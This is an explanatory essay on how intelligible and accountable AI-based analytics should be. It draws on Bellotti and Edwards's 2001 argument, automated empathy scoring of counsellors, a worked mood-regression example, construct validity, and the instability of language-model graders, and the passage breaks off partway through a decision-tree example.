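# Intelligibility and accountability in AI-based analytics: why users need to see what a system measures

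## What Bellotti and Edwards meant by intelligibility and accountability

AI-based analytics is software that uses a trained model to turn records of human behaviour, such as speech, writing, body signals or work, into scores, labels or summaries for people to act on. Clinics can use it to grade therapy sessions, and universities can use it to comment on students' drafts. Its designers must decide how much of its workings to show to the people it scores and to those who judge them by the scores. Bellotti and Edwards gave one answer in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), which is about buildings fitted with sensors and predates most of this software. They argued that a system that acts on guesses about people must show those guesses and the grounds for them, and keep its users answerable to one another.

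In counselling, for example, Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015), in *Rate My Therapist*, built a fully automatic system that takes a recording of a session, separates the speakers, transcribes their words and scores the counsellor's empathy. They tested it on 200 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the counsellor listens without judging and encourages clients to talk about changing. Human raters had scored each session for empathy on a seven-point scale, and the software's scores correlated with theirs at 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Atkins, in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research Collaboration* (2017), presented a pilot of a related system, CORE-MI, which gave therapists automated feedback on practice sessions. According to *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled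 Mental Health Tools*, therapists already use several such tools, and CORE-MI reports six measures, including empathy.

The counsellor is the *measured person*, whose behaviour the software scores. The *evaluator* is a supervisor who reads the score and makes a decision about the counsellor. The *construct* is the quality the designers want to measure, in this case empathy, which the raters' manual describes at the top of the scale as "a deep understanding of client's point of view". An *indicator* is a recorded feature that stands in for the construct, here the single words and sequences of two or three words in the counsellor's speech. The *measure* is the whole procedure that extracts the indicators from the recording and computes the score from them.

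A counsellor might get a low score because she lectured the client, or because the software counted the client's words as hers. In about a quarter of the test sessions, the software could not work out which speaker was the counsellor, so Xiao and colleagues had it treat everything anyone said as the counsellor's speech. A user cannot tell from the score alone whether this happened.

### The architecture they objected to

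Bellotti and Edwards, both then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote their essay as a reply to the lead article in a special issue of the journal *Human-Computer Interaction*. The issue was about context-aware computing, the attempt to build devices that adjust to where people are, who is with them and what they are doing. The lead article, *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping of Context-Aware Applications* by Dey, Abowd and Salber, noted that developers had been wiring sensors straight into each application, which made the sensors hard to reuse and the applications hard to change. Dey and colleagues borrowed a solution from ordinary screen interfaces, where a program with a button doesn't need separate code for a mouse and a pen.

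Their architecture puts several layers between the sensor and the application. Take an office system that has to notice meetings:

1. Sensors pick up the badges that people wear.
2. A *widget*, a small program attached to a sensor, turns the signal into a plain fact, such as that a certain person is in a certain room.
3. An *aggregator* collects what the widgets report about one person or place.
4. An *interpreter* combines such facts into a conclusion. If a room holds several people and the sound level is high, it guesses that a meeting is going on.
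5. The application receives the conclusion and acts on it, for instance by sending a message.

A developer can then replace the badges with floor sensors and leave the application alone.

Bellotti and Edwards granted the engineering advantage but were concerned that the layers "separate applications from their own reasoning". People use the application and never see the widgets or the interpreters. Before they let it act for them, they need to know what it is about to do and why. But the application receives only the conclusion "meeting", without the headcount or noise level behind it, so it cannot show them the grounds. Three colleagues and a loud radio might be enough to trigger it, and the person whose calls were then diverted could not find out why. The application is also the natural place to ask the user about an ambiguous reading, because it is the layer closest to the user and has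 information about the task, but when it receives only conclusions it cannot identify which ones are doubtful.

This description is slightly unfair to the target article. Dey and colleagues wrote that widgets withhold details of the sensor, such as its type and accuracy, by default, but that "applications can request this information". They also conceded that their own applications assumed perfectly accurate sensing, called the assumption false, and had begun to experiment with an interface that showed users several possible readings and let them choose. However, the details they listed concern how a sensor obtains its data and do not include the rule by which an interpreter infers a meeting from noise and the presence of people. A wrong guess about human activity would usually arise from that rule. The two groups were not far apart. The project's website, *The Context Toolkit*, lists a technical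 report of July 2002 that Edwards, Bellotti and Dey wrote with Mark Newman on the gap between design, evaluation and this layer of software.

The empathy measure is also built in layers. One component detects speech, another separates the speakers, and a third transcribes what they say. Statistical models of word sequences then produce a score, which a final step adjusts to the raters' scale. Like the meeting application, a screen that receives only the final score cannot show the counsellor that the speaker separation failed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that the number of steps and the statistical models make it hard for a person to trace an error in a session's score to its cause.

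### The thermostat

Bellotti and Edwards illustrated their alternative with a thermostat. A heating or cooling system can measure a room's temperature but cannot determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. People prefer different temperatures, and someone just back from a run wants the room cooler than usual. Builders therefore put the thermostat on a wall where everyone can reach it, so the occupants can choose the temperature.

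A thermostat also displays roughly the temperature that the system is trying to reach, and Bellotti and Edwards drew their main lesson from this display. If the room feels very hot but the display shows a reasonable setting, an occupant with a rough idea of how such a system works can conclude that the cooling has broken down. If the display showed an absurd target, she would instead conclude that somebody had changed the setting, and would respond differently.

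If the thermostat has no display, or the occupants don't know where it is or that it exists, a person in a hot room can't tell a fault from a bad setting, even if the machinery works perfectly. Bellotti and Edwards compared this to building an application that has no access to its own sensing and inference.

The thermostat example makes intelligibility look easier than it is for a measure of empathy. The occupant can check the reading against how warm she feels, and she trusts that feeling. A counsellor can check an empathy score against her own impression of the session, but that impression is much less reliable. Xiao and colleagues wanted an automatic measure partly because they had cited research suggesting that what therapists report about their work may have little correlation with what they do in sessions. When the score and the counsellor's impression disagree, either could be wrong.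 Displaying the final reading would be enough for a thermostat, but the counsellor needs to see at least the passages that lowered the score.

### The two definitions and the four principles

Bellotti and Edwards drew two requirements from this. The first, *intelligibility*, is that systems acting on their own guesses about a situation have to show a user "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about it". Here "know" is shorthand for the data and inferences a system holds, and elsewhere in the essay Bellotti and Edwards put a system's "beliefs" in quotation marks. The second, *accountability*, concerns a system's users. Context-aware systems "must enforce user accountability" whenever, based on inferences about a social situation, they "seek to mediate user actions that impact others".

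For the counsellor, the first part of intelligibility is the score and the record it came from. The third is whatever follows automatically, such as a message to her supervisor. The second part, how the system knows, is the hardest to supply. Xiao and colleagues published a list of phrases typical of high-empathy sessions ("it sounds like", "what I'm hearing") and of low-empathy ones ("you need to", "please answer the"). The list makes the measure much easier to grasp, but they warned that the phrases are illustrations and not the cues the software directly uses. A counsellor who saw the list would therefore still lack an exact account of her own score.

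To meet the two requirements, Bellotti and Edwards proposed four design principles:

1. Tell users what the system can currently do and how it currently reads the situation.
2. Give feedback, both before an action ("What will happen if I do this?") and during and after it ("What am I doing and what have I done?").
3. Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, above all where people share restricted information.
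4. Give users control over actions of the system, and of other users, that affect them, and defer to them where interests conflict.

These principles are defaults, and a designer may drop one if it has too great a drawback, such as slowing the system down, but must do so deliberately. Bellotti and Edwards anticipated an obvious weakness in the fourth principle, which is that a system would be a nuisance if it kept asking permission and pointless if it never acted. They replied that control depends on how easily people get the result they want, and proposed that the system check with users more when there is more doubt about what they intend.

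The essay also lists ten "human-salient details", facts about a situation that people need to behave sensibly in it. Several concern presence, such as who has arrived and who has left. Four concern information, and these apply to analytics almost unchanged.

| Detail | What the user needs to know | In the counsellor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Whether and how the system collects information about her | Does it record every session, or only those she submits? |
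| Construction | What the system does with the information once it has it | Which words count towards the score, and whose? |
| Access | Which people and which other systems can get at it | Can her supervisor see single sessions, or only an average? |
| Purpose | What use they make of it, and whether they keep it for later | Does the score guide her training, or also her pay? |

The list grew out of earlier work on privacy. In *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (1993), Bellotti and Sellen traced certain privacy problems to technology weakening the natural feedback and control people have over the information they give out. For example, a speaker can see who is listening in a room and lower her voice, but she cannot see who is listening through a microphone in the ceiling.

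Bellotti and Edwards had an example from their own circle. *PEPYS* (Newman, Eldridge and Lamming, 1991), from EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, described a program that wrote people's diaries for them. It was meant to help people remember their past better by recording what they did and later presenting it as recognisable episodes. The program used location data collected automatically in the building, and Newman and colleagues gave particular attention to meetings and other episodes with two or more people. People's movements were the indicator from which the program inferred the label "meeting".

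According to Bellotti and Edwards, PEPYS gave people no feedback while it was recording them, and its inferences were frequently wrong. One of the two authors took part in a study to evaluate the system and was surprised to learn that it had been tracking and recording her movements before she volunteered to use it. They reported that such incidents caused some bad feeling among the researchers there. PEPYS showed its users the finished diary, but it gave no sign of recording at the time, when people could still have objected or gone somewhere else.

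Feedback can also be unwelcome. Bellotti and Edwards retold the case of a system at Apple that played sounds whenever other people opened the shared folders on a user's computer. Users had chosen to share those folders, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers went through them, and a few felt invaded. The sounds revealed access that was already happening, but a designer who judged the feature by users' comfort would have removed it.

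### Who owes what to whom

Bellotti and Edwards require the same system to support both intelligibility and accountability at once. Their essay does not divide systems into intelligible and accountable ones, as readers sometimes infer from its title. A system must be intelligible to its users, and it must ensure that they are accountable to each other.

Bellotti and Edwards made a social argument for accountability, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman described how people adjust their behaviour to the setting and to those present, and wrote that everyday activity carries an expectation of "immediate understandability, for all persons present". Computers disrupt this expectation because someone can cause an event in a system without others being able to detect the act or who did it. Bellotti and Edwards held that people respect others' intentions when they can perceive them,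 and behave better when others can see what they do. Their everyday comparison was caller ID, which gave the person answering the telephone some idea of who was calling.

For the empathy score, user accountability mainly concerns the supervisor. It would mean that the counsellor can find out who opened her score and what they did because of it. A log of supervisors' actions could show her this but not why she scored low, and even an excellent explanation of the algorithm could not replace it.

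The essay is not entirely consistent about whether systems can be accountable. Bellotti and Edwards write in one summary heading that systems "must be accountable and so must their users", and in the conclusion they refer to the accountability of "other users and the system itself". Under the heading, though, they require a system only to make its states and inferences understandable, which is the same as intelligibility. Accountability in the sense of having to answer to someone still applies only between people.

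The meaning of "accountability" has since changed. When researchers and regulators apply the term to AI, they usually mean that people can get an explanation and justification of a system's outputs, either from the system or from those who build and run it. In education, for example, designers of software that highlights argumentative sentences in law students' essays have used "algorithmic accountability" to mean making clear to students and teachers how the highlighting works. Bellotti and Edwards would have called most of that intelligibility. The newer term also gives a larger role to the makers, whom their essay left in the background. Users can question the makers, who can change the code in response.

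Here, *user accountability* is Bellotti and Edwards's main sense of the term, in which people who act on others through a system are visible and answerable to them. *System accountability* is the newer sense. A company could provide system accountability by publishing full documentation of its empathy model and answering every question about it. User accountability would still be missing if a clinic's managers read counsellors' scores without telling the counsellors.

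### Which premises survive better models

Some of the argument rested on what computers could not do in 2001. Bellotti and Edwards wrote that context-aware systems "cannot distinguish between a speech and an inappropriately emotional outburst". They advised against complex automatic interpretation altogether, and predicted that systems which apply clever inference to limited data "are destined to fail". Their forecast about capability has held up poorly. *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, a 2023 review, describes how empathy measurement progressed from a single rating for a whole session to labels for single utterances and for different ways of expressing empathy. Language models now grade entire simulated sessions against a list of professional criteria, as in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, a 2026 study. The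 case for intelligibility would be much weaker today if it depended on computers being bad at interpreting people.

Bellotti and Edwards's second premise, which follows the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, was that people improvise, acting on intentions, moods and misunderstandings that no designer can list in advance. This matters less in practice now, because a designer in 2001 had to write rules for each situation and a trained model does not need them. But it still follows, as they observed, that the same facts can support several plausible readings. Xiao and colleagues' human raters, though trained and supervised for the task, reached a reliability of only 0.60 on the empathy scale, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Some of that disagreement is carelessness or fatigue, but some is probably a real difference over what counts as empathy in a given exchange. A model that learns from the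 raters' scores will return a single number that hides this difference.

The premise that holds up best is the one in the thermostat example, that a temperature reading does not settle what it means or what should be done about it. A fair objection is that a modern heating system can learn that an occupant likes the bedroom cool after a run, and can set the temperature before she touches the dial. If she lives alone, a machine may predict "too hot" quite well. But the essay's example also has two occupants, one who keeps turning the heat up and one who keeps turning it down. Even a perfect forecast of both preferences would not settle whose should win, which is for the two of them to decide.

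The counsellor and her supervisor are in this second position. Xiao and colleagues asked what therapists and administrators should do when the software rates a session low and an expert rates it high. They recommended that humans stay involved, that the scores support training and supervision, and that nobody use them to punish. A more accurate model would make such disputes rarer, but people would still have to decide whether a low score is a reason for coaching or for dismissal. In the 2026 simulation study, researchers added the evaluator's feedback to the instructions of a simulated novice therapist, and its average score for motivational interviewing rose from 1.18 to 1.44. The therapist, patient and evaluator were all software, so the result shows that the feedback raised the score, but not whether a client would have felt better understood. Somebody also has to decide that this matters.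 *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, a scoping review of 2026, similarly distinguishes between detecting that a crisis counsellor assessed a caller's risk of suicide and judging whether the assessment was adequate.

The people who decide can rely on an accurate score without an account of where it came from if everyone already agrees on the construct and on what the score is for, as they more or less do with room temperature. But when the person being measured disputes that the indicator captures the construct, she needs to see the indicator to make her case. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025), which deals with people who turn to AI for mental-health support, takes from medical ethics a model of interpretability as a dialogue that depends on consent. In that model, the person concerned helps work out what a reading means, and accuracy alone cannot replace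 her participation.

User accountability is needed even when a system's inferences are accurate. The researcher whom PEPYS tracked was surprised that it had recorded her before she volunteered, and she would have had the same grievance if every entry in her diary had been correct. If anything, better inference would give her more to object to, because the same recording would reveal more about her.

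The architectural separation that Bellotti and Edwards warned about has deepened since 2001, because an application can now get its scores from a model that another company trained and runs. Their remedy was for designers to expose the explanation inside the widgets and interpreters. This assumed that there was a readable rule inside, such as "several people plus noise means a meeting". A trained model may contain no such rule, which makes the remedy harder to apply.

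The essay also contains no experiment. Its evidence is PEPYS, the Apple folders, acquaintances who were exasperated by automatic correction in Microsoft Word, and earlier writing on how people work together. That is enough to show that hidden inference causes trouble. Bellotti and Edwards went further and claimed that full disclosure leaves users "better informed to make decisions", but they did not test this prediction about how people use explanations.

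## How an automated measure turns behaviour into a score

How much a designer can disclose about a measure depends on how the measure works. One useful example is the E-meter, a web page that scores the mood of the text a user types. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) describe how they built it at the University of California, Santa Cruz. A gauge fills and turns green as the text becomes more positive, and empties and turns red as it becomes more negative. The score comes from a linear regression, a formula that a reader can work through by hand, so its errors are easier to find than those of the empathy software.

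### From a text to a gauge

The construct behind the E-meter shifts between training and use. The training data came from EmotiCal, an earlier project in which people wrote short entries about daily experiences and rated their mood in relation to them. E-meter users, however, read that the algorithm assessed how positive or negative their writing was. Mood and tone can differ, as when someone writes a funny account of a miserable day, and the gauge looks the same whichever one the user thinks it shows.

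The scale also builds in assumptions. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) describes two theories behind most emotion recognition. One sorts emotions into a few universal categories, such as fear and joy, and the other places them as points in a continuous space. Critics of both hold that emotions depend on culture and situation. The E-meter uses a continuous space with a single dimension, from -3 to 3. A text about a funeral that was also a happy reunion would probably score near the middle, as would a neutral text about buying stamps.

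Next, the program turns the text into indicators. It cuts each word to its stem, so that "thrilled" and "thrilling" both become "thrill", and looks the stem up in a list of the 600 that best predicted people's ratings. The result is a tally of listed stems that leaves out their order and any words whose stems aren't on the list. Stemming also merges unrelated words. The standard algorithm used here reduces both "tired" and the "tires" of a car to "tire".

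The training labels are the mood ratings that 164 people gave to 6,249 of their own entries. Writers usually know how they felt, so these labels are a better source for mood than the ones developers more often use, which come from outsiders labelling other people's text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much error outsiders introduce. They asked 123 social-media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then had other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 label the same posts. They scored these labels with F1, which reaches 1 only if a labeller finds every emotion the author marked and adds no others. People of the author's own age group, gender and race scored 0.32, people unlike the author 0.28, and the language models 0.40. A model trained on outsiders' labels learns how a post strikes strangers rather than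 how its writer felt, and testing it against more outsiders' labels would not reveal the difference. Self-ratings also have a weakness, because one person's 1 may be another's 2, but the regression treats all ratings as if they were on the same scale.

The regression gives each stem a weight, choosing the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings. The predicted mood *m* is

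*m* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₀₀*x*₆₀₀

where *b* is a constant, each *x* is the number of times a stem occurs in the text, and each *w* is that stem's weight. Springer and Whittaker fitted the weights on 85% of the entries and tested them on the rest, where R² came to 0.25. This statistic compares the model with a crude rival that ignores the text and always guesses the average rating:

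R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ rival's squared errors)

The E-meter's squared errors were therefore three-quarters as large as the rival's, so its typical error was only about 13% smaller (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). Even this may slightly overstate its accuracy for new users. The 164 people wrote 38 entries each on average, and if the data were split by entry rather than by person, the test included people whose habits of phrasing the model had already fitted.

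On the scale from -3 to 3, the predictions were off by 0.95 on average. Springer and Whittaker then stretched the scale to run from 0 to 100, to make the display more continuous and variable. Adding 3 moves the range to 0–6, dividing by 6 shrinks it to 0–1, and multiplying by 100 gives the displayed score:

score = 100(*m* + 3)/6

One point of mood therefore equals 100/6, or 16.67, points on the gauge. The added 3 cancels out of the difference between predicted and true scores, so the average error becomes 0.95 × 100/6 = 15.83 points out of 100. Rescaling adds no information, but a gauge with a hundred positions looks much finer than a scale with seven. A user who gets 60 one day and 70 the next will probably think her mood has changed, although the difference is smaller than the average error.

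This invented text illustrates the whole procedure: "I was not thrilled. My friend left the party and I was tired." The weights below are also invented, and any word without a weight is not on the list.

| Word typed | Stem | Weight | Running total *m* | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (blank page) | | constant, 0.4 | 0.4 | 57 |
| not | not | −0.2 | 0.2 | 53 |
| thrilled | thrill | +1.2 | 1.4 | 73 |
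| friend | friend | +0.6 | 2.0 | 83 |
| party | parti | +0.5 | 2.5 | 92 |
| tired | tire | −0.7 | 1.8 | 80 |

The gauge ends at 80 for a text that most readers would call gloomy, mainly because of "not thrilled". A regression on single words can give "not" a weight, here a slightly negative one, as it would be if people wrote "not" a little more often on bad days. But the formula adds the same −0.2 before "terrible", where "not" ought to raise the score. A large negative weight would correct the score for "not thrilled" but make the score for "not terrible" worse. If the designers had given the pair "not thrilled" a single weight of −1.4 in place of the two separate weights, the total would be −0.6 and the gauge would show 40. One user of the real E-meter complained about this phrase, and Springer and Whittaker acknowledged that using only single words had made it impossible to consider context.

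### Reliability and validity

The E-meter's error figures compare its output with people's ratings. They cannot establish that the ratings, or the words, capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social sciences' way of handling this problem to computing. Nobody can observe a construct such as mood directly, so they start with a simpler case, a person's height. Each reading *ĥₙ* from a ruler is the true height *h* plus an error *εₙ*:

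*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

Averaging many readings of a person's height brings the result closer to the true height if the errors scatter evenly around zero, but if the errors tend in one direction, the average settles on a wrong value. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. The same applies when a clinic averages a counsellor's empathy scores. If the software misrecognises her speech in every session because of her accent, averaging fifty sessions won't remove the error.

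*Reliability* means that similar inputs give similar outputs, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The E-meter always gives the same text the same score, so it passes the easiest test of reliability. It would probably fail a harder one by giving different scores to "I was not thrilled" and "I was unhappy", which describe much the same mood.

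*Construct validity* concerns whether the scores mean what people take them to mean. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the E-meter.

| Aspect | Question | For the E-meter |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | "Not thrilled" should not raise the gauge |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It ignores word order and whatever the writer left out |
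| Convergent | Do the scores agree with established measures of the construct? | Compare them with a standard mood questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Do the scores also track some other construct? | Check whether sociable people score higher in the same mood |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the measure didn't use? | Check them against how well the writer slept |
| Hypothesis | Do they bear out accepted findings about the construct? | Check whether they fall after a bereavement |
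| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | See whether users start writing for the gauge |

Developers usually test a machine learning model by having it predict labels they held back from training. They can't answer any of these questions that way, because the held-back labels come from the same procedure as the training labels, and any fault in that procedure affects both. Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care, where several models were used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The construct was the need for care, but the label was the cost of care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated their needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

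In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a similar effect. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each person twice. One interview consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression, and the answers made up the person's depression score. The other was a life history covering work, relationships, sleep and health. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then predicted the depression score from each transcript. R² was 0.80 for predictions from the symptom interview and 0.27 for predictions from the life history.

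The transcript of the symptom interview contained the answers that made up the score, which makes the interview seem to give a far better measure. The two sets of predictions correlated about equally, at 0.53 and 0.55, with a separate questionnaire on which participants had rated their own symptoms. The interview score itself correlated with the questionnaire at only 0.58, so even predictions that matched the score perfectly would have done little better. The R² of 0.80 is evidence that the model and a clinician score the same answers alike, which is a form of reliability. A clinic that treated it as evidence of validity would overestimate how well the software detects depression in ordinary conversation.

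### The dispute over reading emotions

Researchers agree on a list of symptoms for depression, but they disagree about what an emotion is. Much commercial emotion software relies on *basic emotion theory*, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman, which holds that a few emotions are universal and that each has a characteristic facial expression. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that facial configurations are not "fingerprints" that reliably signal an emotion regardless of context, person and culture, in a passage quoted by the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation. They did not claim that faces are meaningless. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) quotes Barrett's objection that companies can detect a scowl, "but that's not the same thing as detecting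 anger". The paper also cites a workplace study in which emotion software matched people's own reports less than 60% of the time.

*Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), however, suggests that faces carry information about specific emotions, beyond feeling good or bad. Researchers trained a classifier to tell five emotions apart from facial patterns, then tried to predict its output from people's ratings of how pleasant and how energetic they felt. The ratings accounted for at most 14% of the output, though some of the remaining 86% may be the classifier's errors.

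Attempts to measure emotion from bodily signals have had mixed results. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025), in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, ran a competition in which 12 teams used recordings of heartbeat, skin, breathing and muscles to predict how pleasant and how energetic people felt. The recordings came from 30 people who watched eight short videos and reported their feelings with a joystick. Every team beat random guessing in every test, but they beat the baseline used in R², which always guesses the average, only 46% of the time. Seven of the 12 teams beat that baseline on people whose data they had not trained on, but only three did so on unfamiliar videos chosen to evoke the same emotions. Some of the models may have learned how people respond to a particular video, which is of little use for measuring an emotion such as fear.

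Part of the disagreement comes from the word "emotion". *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity* (2026) points out that it has been used for bodily responses, conscious experiences, appraisals of a situation and outward behaviour. The joystick reports concern conscious experience, while a camera records outward behaviour. Nobody can properly test the validity of an "anger" score until its makers specify which of these they mean. Displaying "frowning" is a smaller claim than displaying "angry", and the person on camera can check it by looking in a mirror.

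### Measures made by language models

A language model usually handles "not thrilled" correctly because it processes words in context. It also makes most of the steps above unnecessary. The designer writes a prompt that describes the construct, often with a rubric (a list of criteria for high and low scores), and asks for a number. The designer doesn't have to collect labels or fit weights for the task, but still needs human ratings to check the scores.

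This makes the construct much easier to read. If the prompt for a new E-meter asked for "the writer's mood, whatever the events described", a user who wanted a reading of her tone could object. She could hardly spot that mismatch from 600 weights. But those weights are the entire computation, and anyone who adds them up gets the same 80. A rubric is only an instruction, and the model turns the rubric and the text into a number using billions of weights that don't correspond to any particular construct. A model can be asked to give reasons for its score, but those reasons may not match its computation.

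When a language model does the scoring, even the choice of scale can have hidden effects on the results, because the scale is part of the prompt. The E-meter's change from a scale of −3 to 3 to one of 0 to 100 was only arithmetic and left every text in the same order. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points, whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and put roughly 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). Some of this is rounding, since a three-point scale can't record fine distinctions, but even on 21-point scales, switching between whole numbers and decimals moved scores by 0.08 of the range.

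Sentiment, the closest of the three to mood, was the most stable, with 8–10% of texts changing category, compared with 29–40% for toxicity. On scales with negative numbers, the models rated many more texts as highly toxic, apparently because they used 0 to mean "not toxic" even though it was the midpoint. Jo and colleagues also tried a detailed rubric, but it made almost no difference to the instability. Scores may therefore be unstable even when users can read the rubric and approve of it.

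The effect of wording is less consistent. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers rephrased a prompt while keeping its meaning. Using synonyms changed the results by 3 percentage points, which could have been chance, but rearranging the clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other versions. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), however, cites evidence that small changes to a prompt matter little when the construct is clearly defined. The two findings may be compatible, because *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 64 versions of a prompt generally gave more conflicting results on texts that people also disagreed about. If that explains the difference, wording matters most in borderline cases, where the person being measured has the best grounds to challenge the score.

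The choice of model matters at least as much. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites a comparison across fourteen published studies in which different language models agreed only moderately, with scores from 0.16 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the model sometimes changed whether a result was statistically significant.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined how such differences would affect students. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, using the same official criteria and a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. All twelve correlated about equally with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation depends on whether two graders rank the essays alike, so taking 200 points off every essay would leave it unchanged.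 A company could therefore truthfully advertise the same correlation for a harsh grader and a lenient one. Trained people differ much less in severity. On a set of English essays, two human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models differed by 15–33%.

Replacing one version of a model with the next had effects of similar size. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. A student who handed in equally good work before and after the change would appear to have got much worse, and she couldn't find the reason in her essay or the rubric without knowing which version graded each essay. Running a model several times and averaging the results made its scores steadier but not more accurate, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent error in one direction.

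Some of this can be corrected. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate each model's severity and then adjusted for it. Under one harsh model with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had failed despite a passing human score, and the correction cut this to 10%. However, after the correction another 16% passed despite a failing human score, so about a quarter of the essays still got a different result from the human one. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes studied, but the smallest change required about 100 essays.

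Designers can also avoid absolute scores by asking the model which of two texts shows more of the construct. According to *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, such comparisons are more robust to changes in the prompt or model. But they produce only a ranking, and a counsellor whose session ranks last can't tell from that whether it was bad.

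## Which questions users ask of a measure and how a system answers them

Bellotti and Edwards called for intelligibility but didn't specify which questions a user would ask. Brian Lim and Anind Dey distinguished eight types of question. Dey had led the design of the architecture that Bellotti and Edwards criticised, and in *Toolkit to Support Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2010) he and Lim extended it with software that generates explanations. The table applies the eight types to an invented case, a counselling session that scored 3 out of 7 for empathy.

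| Type | The user's question | What the answer would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What information does the measure use? | The transcript and the speaker labels, but not, say, tone of voice |
| Outputs | Which results are possible? | A scale from 1 to 7, and what each end means |
| What | What is the result this time? | A score of 3 for Tuesday's session |
| Why | Why is it 3? | The indicators that led to the 3 and the passages they came from |
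| Why Not | Why isn't it 5? | Whatever kept this session from a 5 |
| How To | What does a 5 take in general? | Every combination of indicators that gives a 5 |
| What If | What if the session had gone differently? | The score without the lecture in the tenth minute |
| Certainty | How sure is the result? | How often human raters agree when the software gives a 3 |

Students need the same answers about an essay score, but What If is much easier to answer for them because they can delete a sentence and have the draft scored again. The counsellor can only edit the transcript, and the edited version won't show how the client would have responded to something different.

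### Which answers people want, and which ones help

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, compared four of these types in a controlled study with more than 200 participants. Each participant saw examples of a small system's inputs and outputs. Some also got Why, Why Not, How To or What If explanations, and a comparison group got none. All participants then took a test of how well they understood the system.

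People who received Why explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. Those who received Why Not explanations understood it less well than the Why group, but still adequately, and the other two types helped less. One possible reason is that a Why Not answer lists the conditions that failed, so the reader has to work backward from them to the rule. These results come from a system that people could learn in one sitting and whose explanations were always accurate, and many current measures meet neither condition.

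*Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (Lim and Dey, 2009) examined what people want to know about such applications, using scenarios based on four real-world examples. In the first of two experiments, participants described what they would want to know. In the second, Lim and Dey offered participants particular types of information and checked whether these would satisfy them. People generally wanted to know why an application had acted as it did. They wanted more information when its behaviour seemed inappropriate or the stakes were high, and in critical situations they also wanted to know how certain it was. Lim and Dey tested in 2011 how displaying certainty affects people's impressions of a system. Some requests, such as how to change the application's behaviour, could not be answered by explaining the model. The participants were imagining these situations,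 though, and people whose jobs depend on a score might ask for other things.

Later researchers widely adopted the idea of user questions. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) used such questions to sort 222 papers, and noted that researchers do not always collect the questions from actual users. Their collection includes questions that the eight types leave out. Those from work on accountability concern how fair a system's decisions are and how they will affect people's working lives, and those from work on correcting errors concern how a user can tell the system why it was wrong.

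### How the toolkit finds the answers

A program can answer the Inputs, Outputs, What and What If questions without knowing how a model works. It can list the model's inputs and possible outputs, and it can answer What If by running the model again on changed inputs. How it answers the other four questions depends on the kind of model. Lim and Dey wrote methods for four kinds of model that were then common in context-aware applications: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and hidden Markov models.

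For rules, a Why answer lists the conditions of the rule that applied, and a Why Not answer lists the unmet conditions of a rule that would have given the other result. A decision tree works similarly, except that the conditions form a branching path. This invented tree labels a session's empathy:

1. Did the counsellor do more than 60% of the talking? If so, the label is "low". If not, go to 2.
2. Did she make at least one reflection (a restatement of what the client meant) for each question she asked? If so, the label is "high". If not, go to 3.
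3. Did she give advice nobody had asked for fewer than three times? If so, the label is "medium". If not, it is "low".
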